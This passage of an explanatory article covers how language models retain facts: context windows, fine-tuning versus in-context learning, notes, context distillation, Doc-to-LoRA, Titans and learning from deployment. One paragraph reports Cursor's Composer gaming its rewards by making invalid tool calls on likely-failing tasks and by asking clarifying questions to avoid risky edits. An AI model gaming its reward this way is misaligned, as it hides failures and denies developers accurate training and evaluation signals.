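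During the chat, the model's answers came from

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, c),$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question, $c$ the earlier text and $\theta$ the weights. In the new session they come from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, with the same $\theta$. To bring the fact back, something has to restore the relevant part of $c$ or change $\theta$. Reopening the old chat restores $c$, because the software feeds the saved transcript to the model again.

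A model can also lose access to a fact before a chat ends, because each prediction depends on at most a fixed number of recent tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the typical limit as about 100,000 tokens. GPT-3's limit was 2,048. Composer 2.5, a programming model from Cursor, accepts up to 200,000, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and some models accept a million or more.

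If the user and the model exchange 20,000 tokens a day, GPT-3's window holds about a tenth of a day's text, Composer's holds ten days' and a window of a million tokens holds 50 days'. A fact mentioned only once, on the first day, eventually drops out of all three. Longer windows also need more memory, because the stored keys and values grow with the text, and many models use very long prompts poorly.

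### Reading a fact and training on it

The obvious alternative is to train the model on the fact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared what Gemini 1.5 Flash could do with the same invented facts after being fine-tuned on them and after reading them in its prompt.

One dataset, which Berglund and colleagues had built earlier, has 3,600 short examples about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description, so an example might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gives the description and asks which of four names fits. With the dataset in its prompt, Gemini was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

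The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because its training data also included a second group of celebrities, whose names appeared both before and after their descriptions. It had learned to follow a description with one of those names, and it tended to choose them regardless of the description. The near-zero score is therefore partly due to which wrong answers were available. But the model also showed no sign of being able to identify Barrington from the film.

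The training loss helps explain this. For a sentence with name $A$ followed by description $B$, the loss is

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A).$$

Gradient descent on this loss makes the description more likely after the name. The test needs $p(A \mid B)$, the probability of the name given the description. Bayes' rule says that

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)},$$

so the trained probabilities do imply the right answer, but nothing in the loss makes the network carry out that calculation. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match the description in the question to the one in the sentence and retrieve the name beside it. The order matters much less.

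The difference was smaller on other tests. One test used a hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. Reading the comparisons in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning for reversing them. The nonsense may have been part of the difficulty, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made Gemini considerably worse at using them from its prompt. On 69 examples of simple logical arguments, fine-tuning did better than chance, and reading did much better than fine-tuning.

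Lampinen and colleagues also wrote 2,200 short documents about an invented world of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other statements in the documents supported the same conclusions. Reading the documents in the prompt hardly helped with categories about which they gave only one fact. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests when it read the documents than when it was trained on them. The full set was too long to be useful in a prompt, so the researchers included only an eighth of it. Facts in the context are usually easier to reason with than facts in the weights, but this depends on the model, the material and its length.

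Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the researchers also trained on conclusions the model had generated in context. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to infer what followed from the dataset as a whole. On the celebrity reversals, this worked about as well as putting the original sentences in context, and on several other tests it worked better. For the Lima office, the added text might include "A four o'clock meeting in Lima won't work on a Friday". A model trained only on the original sentence may not make this inference, though a person who heard the closing time could make it when needed.

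### Notes and stored memories

Most chat services that remember their users do so without changing the model's weights. A model or another program writes a note, such as "Lima office closes at 3 on Fridays", and the software adds it to later prompts, either every time or when a search finds it relevant. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to the diaries and whiteboards used by people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. The post lists several versions, including user profiles, instruction files for programming agents, and summaries that replace a conversation when it grows too long.

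This works well for a closing time, but less well when the lesson is hard to put into a sentence or when the model didn't realise it would matter. The note keeps only what the writer chose to include, and the later model has to find it and know when it applies.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much systems gain from their own earlier work. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables and columns change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

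To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with its experience and without it:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the average reward. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 25 per cent.

The best system kept the whole history in its context. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gained an average of 25.4 per cent across six kinds of task, compared with 18.2 per cent when the same model kept notes instead. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run. Even with the whole history, agents relied too heavily on recent cases, and some stuck to early mistakes despite being told that their answers were wrong. The full-history system dropped old text only when the window overflowed, so the result applies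 mainly to histories that fit in the window, and notes matter most for longer ones.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested longer sequences of professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents saved notes, skills and other material, while their weights stayed frozen. The best one, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. Letting agents revise a failed submission after feedback raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. A low pass rate may come from difficult assignments as much as from poor learning.

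### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Putting the fact into the weights makes room in the prompt but can damage what the weights already hold. Researchers have known about this since at least 1989, and call it catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. A model with two weights is enough to produce it:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

Suppose both weights are 1, so the model correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Now we train it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second component of this input is zero, so gradient descent changes only $w_1$, which goes to 3. The model then outputs 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the correct output for both inputs. Alternating between the two examples during training would find these weights, but training on the new one alone never changes $w_2$.

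Replay, which mixes old examples with new ones, works well if the old examples are available and not too numerous. Other methods protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged.

Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting is now less of a problem than older research suggests. That research mostly used small networks, and larger and pretrained networks forget less. A network that can no longer do an old task often still holds the information it needs, so retraining its last layers a little restores the ability. Developers also train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

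This is partly convincing, but those stages use large, carefully mixed datasets, and one sentence about an office is a much smaller and odder thing to train on. The model can memorise the sentence without being able to use it, as in the celebrity test, and many small updates for many users could still damage the model. The essay says that scale and pretraining have reduced interference without eliminating it. It also mentions loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks.

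### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model without the context to give the answers it would have given with it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the loss for one question as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first distribution comes from the original model, called the teacher, which can see the context $c$. The second comes from the student, a copy whose weights $\theta_c$ start out the same and then change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the measure of difference that Genewein and colleagues used for the coin flips. Written out, it is

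$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

For the Lima office, the procedure goes like this:

1. A language model reads the chat and writes questions about it, such as "When does the Lima office close on Fridays?"
2. The teacher answers each question with the chat in its prompt.
3. The student gets the question alone, and gradient descent moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

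If the teacher gives "three" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, with the remainder on one other answer, the divergence is about 1.76. Training reduces it towards zero. The teacher can reason about the chat as it answers, so its answers can include reversals and other conclusions. As with the extra training text in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a model first learns in context and then provides the material for changing the weights.

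If none of the questions concerns Friday meetings, the loss doesn't directly train the student to answer questions about them. Writing more questions helps but takes time. The table shows results for Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, on a hundred reading-comprehension questions. A score of 1 matches the model's performance with the passage in its prompt. The last row shows the faster method from the same paper.

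| How the passage got into the weights | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 8.8 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 seconds |

The first row is an upper bound, because nobody knows the later question in advance. But it shows that the weight change could store the answer, so the other distillation runs fell short because of their training data.

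### From a document to a weight change in one pass

Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads a document and outputs the weight change directly, without running gradient descent for each document.

The weight change has a compact form known as LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing every number in a matrix $W$ separately, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

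$$W' = W + \alpha B A.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, changing it fully takes a million numbers. With a rank of 8, as in Charakorn and colleagues' main experiments, $A$ has eight rows and $B$ has eight columns, so the change takes only 16,000 numbers.

The frozen language model first processes the document. The hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights of its own, takes the resulting activations and computes $A$ and $B$ for each layer. Its training uses the distillation loss again, now averaged over many documents:

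$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$H_\phi(c)$ is the weight change for document $c$, and training adjusts only the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$. The researchers trained it on about 3.2 million passages, most with ten generated questions each. After this slow outer loop, the hypernetwork can store a new document in a single quick pass. It processes longer documents one chunk at a time and joins the results into a weight change of higher rank.

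In one test, the model had to report a four-digit number hidden in a long text after the hypernetwork had turned the text into a weight change. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window, although the hypernetwork had trained on no more than 256 tokens at a time. But the researchers had trained a separate hypernetwork for this test, using the same question every time. It could therefore learn to look for a number and ignore everything else, which would not work for an ordinary conversation.

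Results on real documents were mixed. The table gives scores on three sets of questions about long documents, again relative to the model with the text (shortened where necessary) in its prompt.

| Question set | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation, 25 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.481 | 0.528 |
| QASPER | 0.534 | 0.480 |

Doc-to-LoRA took about a fifth of a second per document, a real advance over distillation, which took more than seven minutes. On two of the three datasets, though, the model did only about half as well as it did with the document in its prompt. With Mistral 7B as the language model, every method of this kind did little better on long documents than the model did with no document, and Charakorn and colleagues did not explain why.

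Storing a text could also make the model worse at answering unrelated questions. When the researchers stored the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model scored 0.096 on unrelated factual questions, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt and 0.211 after ordinary distillation. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to store text as if every later question would be about it, because every question in its training was. Adding unrelated questions to the training might help.

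A single document is also an easier case than months of conversations. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that keeping a separate weight change for each document can become unsustainable as documents keep arriving. They combine the hypernetwork's intermediate results for several documents and turn them into one weight change of fixed size, so the documents have to share the space. Combining the intermediate results worked consistently better than merging the finished weight changes. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) instead modifies the hypernetwork to generate the changes for all the layers together.

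### Updating weights while reading

Test-time training builds a training objective out of the text a model is processing and uses it to adjust weights on the spot. Google's Titans design, from the end of 2024, does this with a separate memory network. Each piece of text gives a key $k$ and a value $v$, and a gradient step makes the memory better at producing the value from the key. If the memory is just one matrix $M$, and we leave out some refinements, the update is

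$$M_t = (1-\lambda)\,M_{t-1} + \eta\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\lambda$ how quickly old material fades.

This update adds only the error in the memory's prediction of the value, whereas the simplified attention that Irie and Gershman described adds the full $v_t k_t^{\top}$ at every token. Familiar text therefore changes the memory very little, and surprising text changes it more. Pretraining sets the rules for forming keys and values and for how much to store and forget.

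*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* summarises results in which a fine-tuned Titans model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy at a million tokens on a test that scatters facts through very long texts. The largest model in the experiments had 760 million weights, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The memory network doesn't grow with the text, so it has to overwrite or blur old material at some point.

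Changing weights during a chat doesn't by itself make the fact about Lima last. If the software resets the memory network afterwards, the fact disappears just as it would if it were held only in the activations. If the software saves the network, it has to keep separate weights for each user. Companies now run many users' requests through the same weights at once, and separate weights would make this less efficient.

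*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting parts of a model change at more than two speeds. It describes attention as adapting with every token and keeping nothing once the context is gone, and the MLP weights as fixed after training. Its design, Hope, replaces each MLP with a series of blocks that update at different intervals. If one block updated every 500 tokens and another every 10,000, a conversation of 20,000 tokens would change the first 40 times and the second twice. The first block would pick up new material faster but also lose it faster.

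In the most relevant experiment, a model learned two languages in turn, Manchu and Kalamang. According to the overhang post, a model using ordinary in-context learning largely lost the first language after starting the second. Adding blocks with different speeds reduced the loss, and with three of them the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language. For a related version of the design, the researchers added such blocks to a Llama model with eight billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The resulting model did better than in-context learning at learning new categories one after another.

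These results suggest that intermediate speeds can protect earlier learning within a long sequence. They don't yet show a model learning from separate conversations over months. The largest model built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights. Almost all of them could change in a session, which makes serving many users harder than with Titans.

### Systems that learn from use

Cursor already updates a deployed model from what its users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle for their programming model Composer that takes about five hours:

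1. Users work with the current model, and the company collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep the model's edits.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The company tests the new version and, if it finds no serious decline, releases it.

In a test with users, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor had earlier used a similar method for Tab, its model for suggesting code. The new version of Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

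This is lasting learning from use, but it wouldn't preserve the Lima closing time. The training combines reactions from many users, who all get the same new weights. One user's fact would have almost no influence, and if the model did learn it, it might appear in another user's session. The company is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to remembering what a customer has taught the model.

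Composer also learned some bad habits from its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files, so it learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A company can test one shared model every five hours, but it would be much harder to test millions of personal ones that change during every conversation.

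In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) let a model change its own weights without gradient descent. The model, an open one with 27 billion weights, had access to those weights and its graded answers, and could run itself. It looked for the cause of its mistakes, edited the weights and tested the edits on practice problems. One edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points, and its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in the same family either made no edits or made edits that damaged them. The gain lasts because it is in the weights, but the model improved at a type of problem for which it had graded answers, which is different from storing what someone mentioned in a chat.

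### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, for most practical purposes, a model can make what it learns last by writing notes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context and detailed documentation that it can look up. The post illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then a better model may be available to read the old memories, shorten them and carry on. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days.

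On this view, today's notes work poorly because models are bad at writing and using them, and developers can train models to do both better. They could have one copy of a model finish a task and write notes for a new copy, then reward the first copy according to how well the new one does on related and unrelated tasks. The author hadn't tried this. Notes also have practical advantages over personal weights, because people can read and correct notes, and a company can pass them to its next model, whereas weight changes made for one model generally won't fit another.

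The case for changing the weights is that experience should improve how a model thinks as well as what it can look up. The overhang post suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines representations a model already has, while training can build new ones. Byrnes's argument also supports changing the weights, because a model with frozen weights uses the same network for its thousandth page of notes as for its first. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

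Lampinen's essay leaves two possibilities open. A combination of notes, retrieval and occasional distillation may be enough, and the main obstacles may be cost and engineering. Or the problem may be the sharp division between context and weights, since human memory isn't so sharply divided between timescales. Lampinen points out that a context can't hold unlimited notes and that developers can't distil every context into the weights.

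The case for notes is already strong for individual facts. The Lima closing time takes about a dozen tokens, and a model that reads it can use it more flexibly than one that has only trained on the sentence. Skills are harder to capture in notes. Sonnet 4.6 gained less from notes than from its full history, so either its notes left out something useful or it used them poorly. Better notes or weight updates might close that gap, but neither benchmark can be used to determine which, because Asawa and colleagues and *Continual Learning Exam* report only on systems that keep the language model's weights frozen. A fairer test would give two copies of a model the same months of work, let one keep notes and train the other on its experience, and then give them a task new to both.
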